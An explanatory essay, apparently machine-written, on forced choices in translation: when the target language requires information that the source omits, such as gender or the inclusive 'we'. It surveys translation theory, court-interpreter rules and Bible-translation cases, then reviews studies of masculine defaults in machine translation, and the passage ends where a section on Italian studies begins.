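# How language models should fill in what the source leaves out and the output form requires

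## What a forced choice is, and the four ways to handle one

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and much translation software, sometimes have to answer in a form that requires more information than they have been given. For example, the English sentence "I hired a worker" doesn't specify whether the worker was a man or a woman, but an ordinary Spanish translation needs either *trabajador* or *trabajadora*. Choosing between them is a forced choice, which is a decision that the output form requires but the source does not settle. The source is the text, data or request that the model works from, and the output form is the language, data format or other medium in which it must answer.

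Human translators had this problem long before there were language models. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson used the same English sentence to show what a Russian translator needs to know. One thing is whether the hiring was completed, because the verb has to be *nanjal* (completed) or *nanimal* (not completed). The other is whether the worker was a man or a woman, because the noun has to be *rabotnika* or *rabotnicu*. These two choices give four Russian sentences for the one English sentence. Jakobson doesn't mention a third choice, the speaker's gender. Russian past-tense verbs agree in gender with their subject, and both of his verb forms are masculine. A woman would have said *nanjala* or *nanimala*.

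Translating back into English requires different choices. None of the Russian sentences specifies whether the speaker "hired" or "has hired" the worker, or whether it was "a" worker or "the" worker. Jakobson reports that the linguist Sergei Karcevski compared a chain of such translations to a series of bad currency exchanges, each losing a little of the original value. A forced choice can also add information. Jakobson calls translation a kind of reported speech, in which the translator passes on somebody else's message, so a Russian reader who sees *rabotnicu* will assume that the speaker mentioned a woman.

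The example illustrates a principle that Jakobson took from the anthropologist Franz Boas. A language's grammar, unlike its vocabulary, determines which aspects of an experience speakers must express, and of the options it provides "one or the other must be chosen". English speakers are so used to their own obligatory categories, such as tense and number, that they notice those of other languages more easily. Aikhenvald (2015), in *Evidentials*, quotes Boas on languages that require speakers to indicate whether they saw, heard or inferred what they are reporting. In Hinuq, a language of Daghestan, speakers use one verb form to say that their father lived to be 80, which they know at first hand, and another to say that a stranger lived to be 120. Anyone translating "He lived to be 80" into Hinuq would therefore have to find out whether the speaker knew the man.

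Jakobson concluded that languages differ essentially in what they oblige their speakers to say. Speakers of any language can say much the same things, because they can always add words to supply what its grammar lacks. Old Russian, for example, had a special form for exactly two brothers, which can be translated into English by adding the word "two". Translating in the other direction, into a language that requires the category, is harder because the translator needs information that the source may leave out. Jakobson's idea is now often called the Boas-Jakobson principle, the name the linguist Guy Deutscher uses in The Paris Review's *Guy Deutscher on 'Through the Language Glass'*.

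In another of his essays from 1959, Jakobson located the difference between languages in what speakers "must or must not" convey. Zaefferer (1995), in *Sum*, a posting to a mailing list for linguists, suspects that he meant "need not", which is surely right. The correction makes the principle more precise, because English speakers may mention a worker's sex but need not. The person who said "I hired a worker" could have said "I hired a woman", and a translator usually cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate or the point never came up.

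### Four responses

Jakobson's essay covers most of the possible responses to a forced choice. Two appear in his example of translating "She has brothers" into a language that has one form for two things and another for more than two. The translator can choose for the reader and write "She has two brothers", or leave the choice to the reader and write "She has either two or more than two brothers". A third response, asking the speaker, appears in the example of the hired worker. Jakobson warns that the question may seem "irrelevant or indiscreet", even though Russian grammar requires an answer.

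Jakobson gives no rule for choosing on the reader's behalf. A human translator can decide case by case, but software that handles millions of sentences will follow some pattern whether or not anyone planned it. It therefore helps to define a default, the option used when nothing in the source or the context settles the choice. The usual candidate is the unmarked form, roughly the one speakers can use without asserting anything about the point in question.

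The sentence about "either two or more than two" brothers is true in exactly the same circumstances as "She has brothers", but hardly anyone would say it. It makes the listener consider a question that the speaker never raised. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of natural language as a replacement for formal languages, describes the same problem in translating an English text about a nurse. To keep the nurse's gender open in a language that marks it, the translator may have to add a statement that the gender is unspecified, which makes the translation longer than the original. Software can leave the choice to the reader more neatly by giving alternatives, which are two or more complete outputs, one for each reading. A similar option is the stated assumption, a single output with a note identifying the reading it assumes.

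Asking means putting a clarifying question to the user before finishing the output. Jakobson's warning is about how the speaker will take the question. The speaker also has to be reachable, and whoever wrote an old letter, or one product review in a batch of ten thousand, is not.

Neutral wording satisfies the output form without settling the open question. It is the one response that Jakobson does not offer for the worker. He comes closest when he recommends circumlocution for languages that lack a word, as when Chukchi, a language of northeast Siberia, rendered "screw" as "rotating nail". That fills a gap in vocabulary, whereas neutral wording avoids a choice that the output form would otherwise force. Zaefferer's posting is more relevant, since it announces an argument that languages with many obligatory choices also have standard ways of weakening them. For example, English requires a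 choice between singular and plural but also has the phrase "one or more". If the argument holds generally, some neutral wording will often exist, and the harder question is whether it sounds natural.

Readers may assume a person's sex even when the sentence doesn't specify it. Deutscher's first language is Hebrew, which has no word for "friend" that fits both sexes. He reports that when he hears the English word, he automatically assumes the friend is a man or a woman, and is slightly shocked when he is wrong. He offers this as an anecdote and doesn't know whether native English speakers do the same.

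### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

People call all sorts of unclear language "ambiguous", and much writing on AI does too. For forced choices it pays to be stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates three things:

- An expression is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, like "bat", which can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
- It is underspecified if it has one clear meaning that leaves out a detail. Someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters" has been perfectly clear, and the listener still doesn't know the destination.
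- It is vague if it has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald, others clearly are not, and for some there is no saying.

By this standard, "worker" is underspecified for sex. It has one meaning that covers both men and women, just as "aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister.

Any of the three can lead to a forced choice. Spanish has no everyday word that covers both kinds of bat, so a translator must write *murciélago* for the animal or *bate* for the equipment. A database that stores height in centimetres requires a number even when the source has only the vague "a tall man". But the differences among the three affect what counts as a mistake. A speaker who says "bat" nearly always means one of the two things, so the wrong Spanish word is a mistranslation. With "worker", the speaker may not have had the person's sex in mind, so either Spanish noun adds information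 the speaker didn't give, even when that information is correct.

Different fields use these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some cognitive linguists use "vagueness" for what it calls underspecification. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in machine translation, uses "ambiguous" for a person whose gender the source doesn't indicate, which is underspecification in the stricter vocabulary. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) works on the border between vagueness and underspecification. It measures how many different valid interpretations a description permits without classifying it as either, which may be sensible for engineering.

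Research on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, uses "underspecification" more narrowly. *LHAW* (2026) reserves the term for requests that lack critical information, and checks the effect of removing a detail by letting agents attempt the task without it. If they consistently fail, the missing detail counts as "outcome-critical". The worker's sex would not count, because a model can always produce a fluent Spanish sentence with one noun or the other. Forced choices are easy to overlook because the output is fluent and no error message appears.

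Almost every source leaves something out. "I hired a worker" also omits the worker's height, age and shoe size, but a translator can write the Spanish sentence without knowing them. An omission becomes a forced choice only when the output form requires the missing information, so the same sentence can force a choice in one output form but not in another.

### Common forced choices

The following cases come up most often.

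- Gender: Finnish *hän* and Turkish *o* can each refer to a man or a woman. An English translation with "he" or "she" needs a decision that may be absent from the source, as *Translate With Care* (2025) points out.
- Number: a noun from a language without grammatical number has to become "brother" or "brothers" in English.
- Formal or informal "you": French speakers use *vous* to a stranger or a teacher and *tu* to a friend or a child, in the examples of *Language, Thought, and Reality* (2022). English "you" fits all four.
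- Older or younger sibling: in the word list for Tlingit, a language of Alaska, Boas's *Handbook of American Indian Languages* (1911) gives one word for a man's elder brother and another for his younger brother.
- "We" with or without the listener: Jarawara, a language of Brazil, has a "we" that excludes the person addressed. To translate "We saw their old camp", one must know whether the listener was there.
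- A required data field: a customer writes "Order 4471 arrived on Tuesday", and the company's form has a "sentiment" field that accepts only "positive" or "negative" and cannot stay empty.
- The visible traits of a person in a generated image: the request is for "a nurse at a desk", and a realistic picture of the nurse's face will suggest an age, a sex and a skin colour.

Boas's principle concerns grammar, but the Tlingit case on the list concerns vocabulary. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026), which sorts the obstacles translators meet, classifies such words under "specificity" because their apparent equivalents in the other language include more or less detail. A single word can be more detailed than its equivalent in one respect and less detailed in another. The Tlingit term for a man's younger brother is also used for a woman's younger sister, so it specifies that the sibling is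 younger but not the sibling's sex. A translator into English who doesn't know the sex of the person whose sibling it is must choose between "brother" and "sister".

The problem has the same structure for data forms and images, though they aren't languages in the ordinary sense. *Position* observes that turning a request into a formal specification often means choosing among options to which the speaker was indifferent. Jakobson counted rendering words in nonverbal signs as a type of translation. An image is probably the most demanding output form on the list, because it can leave so little unspecified.

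### Context first

A model should search the available context before choosing any of the four responses. A choice is forced only if the source leaves it open, and the next sentence settles many choices that look open. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which does not specify whether the meat is cooked or raw. Bringing it raw would be a mistake for a waiter but not for a butcher. Jakobson made the general point about chains of translation, where less is lost when the context is richer.

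All four responses are worse if the model doesn't first look for the missing information. A default may contradict a fact stated two lines later. Neutral wording leaves out information the reader could have had, alternatives include a version the context has already ruled out, and a question makes the user repeat what is already in the conversation. Where to look depends on the task, but it normally includes the rest of the document, earlier messages, attached files and any records the model is allowed to consult. Sometimes people can supply the information in advance. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on machine translation for 1,600 languages, describes source paragraphs that come with contextual notes. The translators had instructions to add a line such as "Sam is female" where a person's gender was obvious in the original but would disappear in translation.

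Context here means evidence about the particular case, not a general fact such as most workers in a trade being men. That fact makes a guess more likely to be right, but the choice is still a guess, and if a model always goes with the majority, all its mistakes will be about people in the minority. First names fall between the two kinds of evidence, since "Maria" is a strong sign of gender and "Alex" is a weak one.

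The Spanish version of "I hired a worker" shows what remains once the search is over. It is a simpler case than the Russian one. The verb *contraté* suits a speaker of either sex, and although Spanish also distinguishes completed from uncompleted past actions, the hiring of one worker naturally reads as completed. Only the worker's sex is left. If the message continues "She starts on Monday", the translation is *Contraté a una trabajadora* and there is nothing further to decide. If the message ends there and the conversation holds no other clue, the model can do one of the following:

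| Response | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Default | *Contraté a un trabajador* |
| Neutral wording | *Contraté a una persona* ("I hired a person") |
| Alternatives | *Contraté a un trabajador* (a man) / *Contraté a una trabajadora* (a woman) |
| Clarifying question | "Was the worker a man or a woman?" |

The neutral version doesn't reveal the worker's gender, because *persona* is grammatically feminine whoever the person is, but it omits the fact that the person is a worker. Asking the user works because a particular worker exists and the user has presumably met them. With "I want to hire a worker", there may be no particular worker to ask about yet, but the Spanish noun still needs a gender.

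## What translators are expected to do when the source is silent

Translation scholars have no agreed rule for forced choices. Most describe what translators do without giving advice. The firmest instructions come from professional codes, especially those for court interpreters.

### Added information

Scholars call it explicitation when a translation spells out more than its source. Jean-Paul Vinay and Jean Darbelnet introduced the term in 1958 for stating outright what the source leaves implicit "because it is apparent from either the context or the situation". In *Explicitation and implicitation in translation*, Becher (2011) quotes their definition, finds it vague and reviews the research that grew out of it.

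Kinga Klaudy's standard classification distinguishes four types of explicitation. Obligatory explicitation follows from differences in grammar or vocabulary. Spanish, for example, has two verbs for "to be", so a translator of "She is nervous" must choose between *Es nerviosa* (she is a nervous person) and *Está nerviosa* (she is nervous at the moment). Optional explicitation follows from style, as when "our people" in an English company report becomes "our employees" in German. Pragmatic explicitation helps readers who lack local knowledge, so *die Alster* becomes "the lake Alster" for people who don't know Hamburg. The fourth type supposedly comes from the process of translating itself, but Becher could not think of an example and notes that Klaudy doesn't give one.

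Omitting an obligatory addition makes the sentence ungrammatical, as Bakti (2025) points out in *The development of interpreting competence*, while omitting an optional one does not. Obligatory explicitation can therefore produce a forced choice, but the two are not quite the same. Becher defines explicitness as putting into words something that the addressee "might be able to infer" anyway. If "I hired a worker" is followed by "She starts on Monday", translating "worker" as *trabajadora* fits this definition. Without the second sentence, the translator is still forced to choose a masculine or feminine noun, but the source gives no gender to make explicit.

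Klaudy's fourth type goes back to Shoshana Blum-Kulka, who proposed in 1986 that translations are more explicit than their sources even after allowing for differences between the languages. *PragExTra* (2025), which presents a multilingual collection of pragmatic explicitations, credits Blum-Kulka with the first systematic empirical study of the subject, and Bakti reports that later research supports the hypothesis. Becher thinks researchers should abandon it because Blum-Kulka never explained why interpreting a text should make the translation more explicit, and because a general habit of simplifying would have the same effect. In his own study of business texts translated between English and German, differences between the languages and their conventions were essentially enough to explain the additions. If he is right, comparing two languages shows in advance where translators will make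 most of their additions, whereas Blum-Kulka's hypothesis implies that they will also fill gaps the target language allows them to leave.

Becher's study started from the related observation that translators often add more when translating in one direction than they take out when translating in the other. This could make a wrong guess hard to remove. If a translator guesses *trabajadora* and somebody later translates the Spanish back into English, "I hired a worker" would drop the guess, but "I hired a female worker" would keep it, and readers would have no reason to doubt that the worker was a woman.

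### Each choice limits the next

*Translation as a Decision Process* (Levý, 2012; first published in 1967) begins with a translator who must choose a gender that the source leaves open. The German title of Bertolt Brecht's play *Der gute Mensch von Sezuan* refers to a good human being of either sex. Levý gives the English translator two options, "The Good Man of Sechuan" and "The Good Woman of Sechuan", and rejects "person" because it belongs to a different level of style. The translator has to decide from the play as a whole, and the decision then shapes many later ones, from grammar to the interpretation of the main character and the staging. Levý compares the process to chess, where every move depends on earlier moves.

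Eric Bentley's 1948 version has "Woman" in the title, but Michael Hofmann and John Willett both chose "Person", and David Harrower chose "Soul". Neutral wording was always possible for this title, and these three translators accepted a loss of style that Levý thought too great.

Levý also describes "surplus decisions", which the translator must make but the author did not. His example is the sentence "His Lordship jumps into a cab, and goes to the railroad". Russian has no verb as general as "go", so the translator must say whether His Lordship walks, rides, drives or flies. Levý calls this decision necessary, because the language requires it, and motivated, because the word "cab" settles it. A forced choice is necessary but unmotivated, and Levý thinks this combination carries the greatest danger of misinterpretation. His only remedy is to look for motivation in wider and wider contexts,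 up to the author's complete works and the literary conventions of the period.

Translators can't search forever, and Levý thinks that in practice they look for "a maximum of effect with a minimum of effort". He calls this a minimax strategy, but in game theory that term means making the worst possible outcome as mild as possible, which is a different aim and fits his example better. In the example, a translator wants to put "not a little embarrassed" into French. The literal *pas peu embarrassé* keeps the understatement but may strike purists as an Anglicism, while *très embarrassé* ("very embarrassed") loses the understatement but offends nobody. Levý supposes that 75% of the readers are purists, so the literal version keeps the understatement for everyone but is acceptable French to only a quarter of them. If the values of understatement and pure French simply add up, the literal version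 is worth choosing only if the translator values the understatement at least three quarters as much as the purity of the French. According to Levý, most translators are pessimists and insist on a solution that stays above some minimum standard even with the least sympathetic readers.

The two aims lead to different translations of the sentence about the hired worker. A translator trying to save effort would favour the default, *Contraté a un trabajador*, because it comes to mind first and requires no rewriting. A pessimistic translator would prefer *Contraté a una persona*, which is a little flat but can't be wrong about the worker's sex.

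### Norms

Levý's account concerns the individual translator. In *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation*, the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury (1995) argues that translators in the same culture tend to make the same choices because they follow norms. These are shared ideas about proper behaviour that bind people more than personal habits do but less than absolute rules. Breaking a norm usually has negative consequences. Norms can exist only where people have a real choice and don't make it at random.

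Toury applies this even to changes the target language forces, because there is always more than one way to make them. If translators into Spanish regularly write *trabajador* for a worker of unknown sex, they are following a norm as well as the grammar.

The most basic choice, which Toury calls the initial norm, is between following the source and following the target culture. A translation that reproduces the relationships in the source text has "adequacy", and one that conforms to the norms of its new readers has "acceptability". Adequacy favours neutral wording or alternatives for the hired worker, because both leave the worker's gender unspecified, as the English does. Acceptability favours *un trabajador*, as long as readers are used to the masculine generic, a masculine form used for people of unknown or mixed gender. Toury allows for different norms within a culture, so a publisher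 with an inclusive-language policy might find *un trabajador* unacceptable.

Andrew Chesterman, in *From ‘Is’ to ‘Ought’*, separates the expectations of readers from the standards of the profession. Expectancy norms concern what a translation should look like, and professional norms concern how to produce it. There are three professional norms, and together with the expectancy norms they point to several different responses:

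| Norm | What it asks of the translator | What it favours for "I hired a worker" |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy | Write what readers expect of such a text | The default, for most Spanish readers |
| Communication | Make the exchange work as well as possible | The default in a casual message, a stated assumption if the worker's sex matters |
| Relation | Keep a suitable similarity to the source | Neutral wording |
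| Accountability | Be loyal to the writer, the client and the readers | A clarifying question, or a stated assumption if nobody can answer |

Chesterman resolves such conflicts by looking at what competent professionals do, since their behaviour establishes the norms. This works for a profession with a settled practice but helps less with a new kind of translator whose habits nobody has yet judged competent.

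### The purpose of the translation

Another school of thought holds that translators should decide based on the translation's purpose. The German scholar Hans Vermeer developed this view from the late 1970s under the name skopos theory, after the Greek word for an aim. The translator learns the purpose from the client's brief, which covers things like who will read the translation and what they will use it for.

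On this view, none of the four responses to the hired worker is always correct. In a note to a friend, *Contraté a un trabajador* will do. In a statement for a tribunal hearing a sex discrimination case, the worker's sex could be the central fact, so the translator should not supply it. For a photo caption, the translator should look at the photo.

The weak point of Vermeer's theory is that clients hardly ever specify in a brief what to do about a worker of unknown sex. Translators can usually tell from the brief how much a wrong guess would matter, which helps them decide whether to ask, but they can't learn the worker's sex from it. Critics also worried that serving the client's purpose could mean betraying the author, so Christiane Nord, who shared Vermeer's general approach, added a duty of loyalty to the author as well as to the client and the readers.

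### A case from Bible translation

Bible translators have recorded their reasons for forced choices unusually well. In Mark 4:38, the disciples wake Jesus in a boat during a storm, crying "we are perishing". Neither Greek nor English shows whether "we" includes the person addressed. In a language with separate forms for the two meanings, the translator must decide whether the disciples expect Jesus to drown too.

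The translators into Yagua, a language of the Peruvian Amazon, chose the form of "we" that includes Jesus. tips.translation.bible's *inclusive vs. exclusive pronoun (Mark 4:38 / Luke 8:24)* quotes their reasoning. They considered whether the disciples thought Jesus would die with them, were worried only about themselves, or felt that he at least would survive. They decided on "giving the disciples the benefit of the doubt", reasoning that people who had waited so long to wake him could not have been very selfish.

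Others have chosen the same form for a different reason. For the parallel verse in Matthew, tips.translation.bible's *inclusive vs. exclusive pronoun (Matt. 8:25)* cites advice from SIL International, an organisation that supports Bible translation. SIL preferred the inclusive form, reasoning that the disciples did not yet know who Jesus was and would have assumed that he could drown.

Translators into Marathi, a language of western India, disagreed. Pandita Ramabai's New Testament of 1912 uses the exclusive form, and B. N. Athavle's translation of 1931 uses the inclusive. When the Bible Society revised its own version in the 1950s, it chose the exclusive form over strong protests from H. G. Howard, who chaired the revision committee. Howard argued from the following verses, in which Jesus rebukes the disciples. He thought Jesus did so because they had included him in their fears, whereas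 the Yagua translators thought that including him was to the disciples' credit.

Sometimes the context settles the matter. In Luke 24, Cleopas talks about the authorities in Jerusalem to a stranger on the road, not realising that the stranger is Jesus. The Yagua translators used the exclusive form there. According to tips.translation.bible's *Language-specific Insights*, they did so because Cleopas has just asked whether the man is the only visitor who hasn't heard the news, so he would hardly count him as subject to the same authorities. A single sentence can contain one clear case and one unclear one. In Luke 9:13 the disciples say that "we" have only five loaves and two fish, unless "we" go and buy food. Bible Translation Tools, which instructs translators to work out what the speaker meant, accepts either form for the first "we" but only the exclusive for the second, since Jesus would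 not be going with them to buy the food.

At the Transfiguration, where the disciples see Jesus in glory, Peter says "it is good for us to be here". tips.translation.bible's *inclusive vs. exclusive pronoun (Matt. 17:4 / Mark 9:5 / Luke 9:33)* lists three languages whose translators left Jesus out of that "us" and six whose translators included him. Yagua is in the smaller group, so its translators had no fixed default and decided verse by verse. They could not ask the speakers. In the storm scene, they could have avoided the pronoun with something like "The boat is sinking!", but that would have changed the words of a text whose exact wording matters to its readers. They had to interpret, and in Mark their choice affects how readers will understand the rebuke that follows. A reader with only one of the Marathi versions, and no note on the verse, cannot tell that the Greek leaves the question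 open.

### What professional rules require

The main international standard for translation services is ISO 17100, published in 2015 by the International Organization for Standardization. *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (María Barros, 2017) compares its requirements with practice at the UN. Under the standard, translators must be able to follow the project's specifications and acquire any additional knowledge they need to understand the source. ISO counts the client's own specifications among those a translation must meet, which gives purpose-based theory a practical counterpart.

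*Translation tasks*, a company's list of duties whose wording probably comes from ISO 17100, says that the translator "shall raise any uncertainty as a query with the project manager." Taken literally, this would include uncertainty about the hired worker. But the project manager may know the answer or decide that the point isn't worth raising with the client.

Court interpreters work under stricter rules. The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) gives the example of the English word "child", which can mean a boy or a girl, a son, a daughter or a minor. Some languages require the speaker to specify both gender and kinship. Interpreters must clear up such points before interpreting, and when a word has several possible meanings, the instruction is "do not guess".

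Interpreters should not ask about every ambiguity, however. Lawyers may be ambiguous on purpose, and the Judicial Council wants interpreters to preserve the ambiguity if the other language allows it. For example, "Where did the car hit you?" can refer to a place on the road or a part of the body, and an interpreter who finds a wording with the same two readings should use it. The interpreter should inform the court only when that is impossible.

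A court interpreter who needs to ask what a witness meant follows a set procedure. If a witness says *pinzas*, which in Spanish can mean tweezers, pliers or clothespins, among other things, the interpreter spells the word for the record and tells the judge that it has several meanings. The judge then asks the witness, has the lawyer ask or lets the interpreter ask. The interpreter may not offer two versions as the witness's words, because even "eyeglasses or spectacles" could suggest to a jury that the witness hesitated between them.

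Under these rules, a court interpreter has little choice but to ask whether the hired worker is a man or a woman. The interpreter can't use the default, because that would be a guess, and can't attribute both nouns to the witness. Neutral wording would normally be the next option, but interpreters must also retain every element of the original message, and *una persona* omits the fact that the person is a worker.

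The rules are strict because judges and jurors rely entirely on the interpreter's version. Interpreters can follow them because the speaker is in the room. Nevada Courts' *COPC Commentary 2025* (2025) similarly forbids interpreters to add words and tells them to ask the court's permission before explaining a problem. In healthcare, the standards of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) include one headed "Ask for clarification", which applies, for example, to words whose meaning varies by region.

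### What working translators do

Toury warned that written norms often express a wish to control behaviour, and that readers should take them "with a grain of salt". There is little research to check the norms for silent sources against. *Expectancy and professional norms in legal translation* comes closest, describing experiments in which Danish translators and legal experts evaluated three English translations of the same Danish legal text. They judged, among other things, how more or less explicit wording affected the meaning and the legal style. Such experiments show which finished translations professionals approve of, but not how often they would stop and query a client. Good figures on that are hard to find.

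Translators' own accounts suggest that asking the client about unclear points is acceptable but not automatic. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Cox, 2017) notes that translators often finish a long translation with a few points still unclear, and favours contacting the client over hoping for the best. Some clients, however, want queries only with the finished translation. The translator must then choose an interpretation and flag it as an assumption.

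A sample change log on the website of the American Translators Association (ATA) shows a more formal version of this. The translator concludes that the client must have meant "months", proposes a corrected source sentence and waits for approval. The client accepts the change and asks for it to be made in the original document too. This source contains a mistake rather than a gap, but the same procedure would work when the source doesn't give a worker's sex, since the client could see what the translator assumed and make the final decision.

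### What does not carry over to a model

ISO 17100 doesn't cover interpreting or raw machine translation, even if a person corrects the translation afterwards. A language model therefore falls outside the standard, and its situation differs from a translator's in ways that affect each response.

A translator may spend days on a document and can collect queries while working, and a project manager can answer the easy ones. Someone using a chatbot expects a reply within seconds and has to handle every question themselves. When a company runs thousands of texts through a model overnight, there may be nobody available to answer questions.

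Even an attentive user may not know what the source left out. A translator's client often wrote the source or can reach the person who did, but someone who pastes a foreign landlord's letter into a chatbot only received the letter, and wants a translation because they can't read it. The accountability norm assumes that translators can consult the people they owe loyalty to, but here the chatbot can't consult the writer.

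Levý's calculation about effort also changes. A second complete translation takes a human translator considerable time but takes a model very little, so saving effort is a weaker reason for a model to give only one. His point about early choices still holds, because a model normally writes its answer from beginning to end. Once it has written *trabajadora*, the adjectives and pronouns that follow have to agree with it.

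Human translators also differ from one another. Marathi readers could find the inclusive "we" in one Bible and the exclusive "we" in another, and the difference might show them that the original doesn't specify which is meant. If most of these readers relied on the same model, they would probably all get the same "we".

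## How current models choose when given no instruction

Because of how it produces text, a language model can give every reader the same answer even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one.

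Suppose a model is translating "I hired a worker" into Spanish, has written *Contraté a*, and now gives *un* a probability of 70% and *una* 30%. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token, so the translation continues with *un* every time and the output doesn't show that *una* had a probability of 30%. The same would happen if the probabilities were 51% and 49%.

The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 70/30. At 0.5 it becomes 84/16, at 0.2 it becomes 99/1, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Researchers often choose low temperatures so that others can reproduce their results. A higher temperature would vary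 the worker's gender from one translation to the next, but each would still be a guess.

The model largely settles the worker's gender when it writes the article, before it reaches the word for "worker". Spanish articles have to agree with their nouns, so after *un* the model is much more likely to write *trabajador* than *trabajadora*. The 30% for *una* isn't all for a female worker, since *una* could also lead to the neutral wording *una persona*.

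Gender agreement is less reliable when there is no noun or pronoun to agree with. Italian usually omits the word for "you", and *ConGA* includes a model's translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" that describes the same person first as *asciutta* (dry, feminine) and then as *bravo* (nice, masculine).

Within a single occupation, though, models are very consistent. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems, including Google Translate and Claude 3.5, on translating 9,805 short English texts into French and Greek. The texts were about people in 436 occupations and gave no clue to their gender. On average, the systems used one gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 of the occupations, and in every text for 293. It made little difference whether the text was a short story, a news report or a conversation. Greedy decoding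 would produce this pattern, but so would sampling from a model that gave one gender a 99% probability each time, and the translations alone can't show which it was.

### Scoring a choice that has no right answer

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the standard test of gender in machine translation, which was assembled from two earlier collections of English sentences. A typical item is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use *la doctora*. Software finds the word for "doctor" in the translation and checks whether its gender matches the pronoun's.

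The translation systems tested in 2019 did badly. The best for Spanish, Amazon Translate, got the gender right in 59.4% of its translations, and accuracy was higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job. These translations can be scored because "he" or "she" gives the person's gender in all but 240 of the 3,888 sentences. "I hired a worker" has no such pronoun, so there is no correct gender to score against, and nobody can tell from one translation whether a system tends to choose one gender.

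Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues therefore count the choices over many sentences and compare the total with a reference. Their measure, GRAPE (for "Gender Ratio Probabilities"), is

GRAPE = (observed share ÷ reference share) − 1

The masculine score compares how often a system uses masculine forms with a reference rate, which can be an even split or the actual proportion of men in the occupation. A score of 0 means the system matches the reference exactly, 1 means it uses masculine forms twice as often, and −1 means it never uses them.

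Claude 3.5 used masculine forms in about 94% of its gendered French translations (a score of 0.87 relative to an even split). The share was higher for stereotypically male jobs, 93% for jobs without a strong stereotype, and about 39% for stereotypically female jobs. The model therefore defaults to the masculine unless the occupation is strongly associated with women, in which case it often uses the feminine. On average, the six systems kept the person's gender open with neutral wording in fewer than 15% of cases.

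### Fifteen systems translating from Basque

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated WinoMT into Basque to remove the gender from its pronouns, so the test no longer had right answers. After removing duplicates and adapting the content to local conditions, they had 1,827 sentences covering 78 occupations.

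Fifteen systems translated these sentences into Spanish, and fourteen also translated them into French. They included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Google Translate and several systems built specially for Basque. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the occupations in the translations, with 95.5% accuracy in a manual check of 100 sentences, and the researchers worked out each one's gender from its article or ending. They compared the results with figures from the Basque public employment service on how many men and women do each job.

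Occupations with more women got more feminine translations, to some extent. In Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, at 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A correlation of 0.49 means that the gender makeup of the real workforce accounts for about a quarter of the variation between occupations in the model's output. Training on Basque text seems to strengthen the correlation. The largest version of Latxa, a Basque adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.1, scored 0.41, while the original model scored 0.22.

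A system could rank the occupations perfectly and still use far too many masculine forms for all of them, because correlation doesn't measure the overall level of masculine forms. GRAPE measures that level, and on it every system overproduced the masculine in both languages.

Housekeepers had the most extreme score. In the Basque Country 96.5% of them are women, so the reference share for men is 3.5%. The masculine score in Spanish, taken over all the systems, was 23.4. Adding 1 gives 24.4, and 24.4 times 3.5% is about 85%. In other words, the systems used a masculine form for roughly 85% of housekeepers in an occupation where men are fewer than one in 25. The same calculation works for other occupations:

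| Occupation | Women in the job | Masculine GRAPE score, Spanish | Implied share of masculine forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% |

GRAPE scores for different occupations aren't directly comparable, because when the reference share is tiny, even a moderate number of masculine translations produces a huge ratio. The last column shows that hairdressers have a larger share of masculine forms than housekeepers, although their score is only a quarter as high. The percentages are also approximate. The published figures for cashiers imply a masculine share of 104%, so there must be an error in them.

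Vocabulary also complicates some of the rows. Stanovsky and colleagues note that the Spanish word for a tailor, *sastre*, has no feminine form, so a masculine translation is hardly a choice. One Spanish term for a housekeeper, *el ama de llaves*, is feminine despite its masculine-looking article, and a method that identifies gender by the article could miscount it. That wouldn't explain the French score for housekeepers, which is slightly higher than the Spanish one. Icelandic is an extreme case. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites a survey of 394 Icelandic occupation terms in which 381 were masculine, whatever the person's gender, so a test that counts masculine nouns in Icelandic would mostly measure the language's vocabulary rather than the model's choices.

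The systems rarely overused feminine forms. Only ten scores showed a system using the feminine more than twice as often as the workforce figures suggest, and most of those were errors. One system translated the word for a Basque police officer as *la Ertzaintza*, the police force. Nursing was the only occupation for which several systems consistently used mostly feminine forms, and the share of feminine forms exceeded the real share of women by less than a fifth.

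Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from Spanish and English into Basque. The systems had no gender to add, and whether the original referred to men or women had little effect on translation quality. The systems default to the masculine mainly when the output form requires a gender.

The study has some limits. Its sentences follow templates, and small changes to a prompt can noticeably change what a language model writes. Claude Sonnet 4 and the Llama models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes any leaning look as strong as possible. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the results don't show what it would do if it reasoned about the worker's gender before writing the article.

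### Isolating the default

Occupations carry stereotypes, and most test sentences contain other clues. Two 2026 studies of English-to-Italian translation come closer to measuring the default itself.

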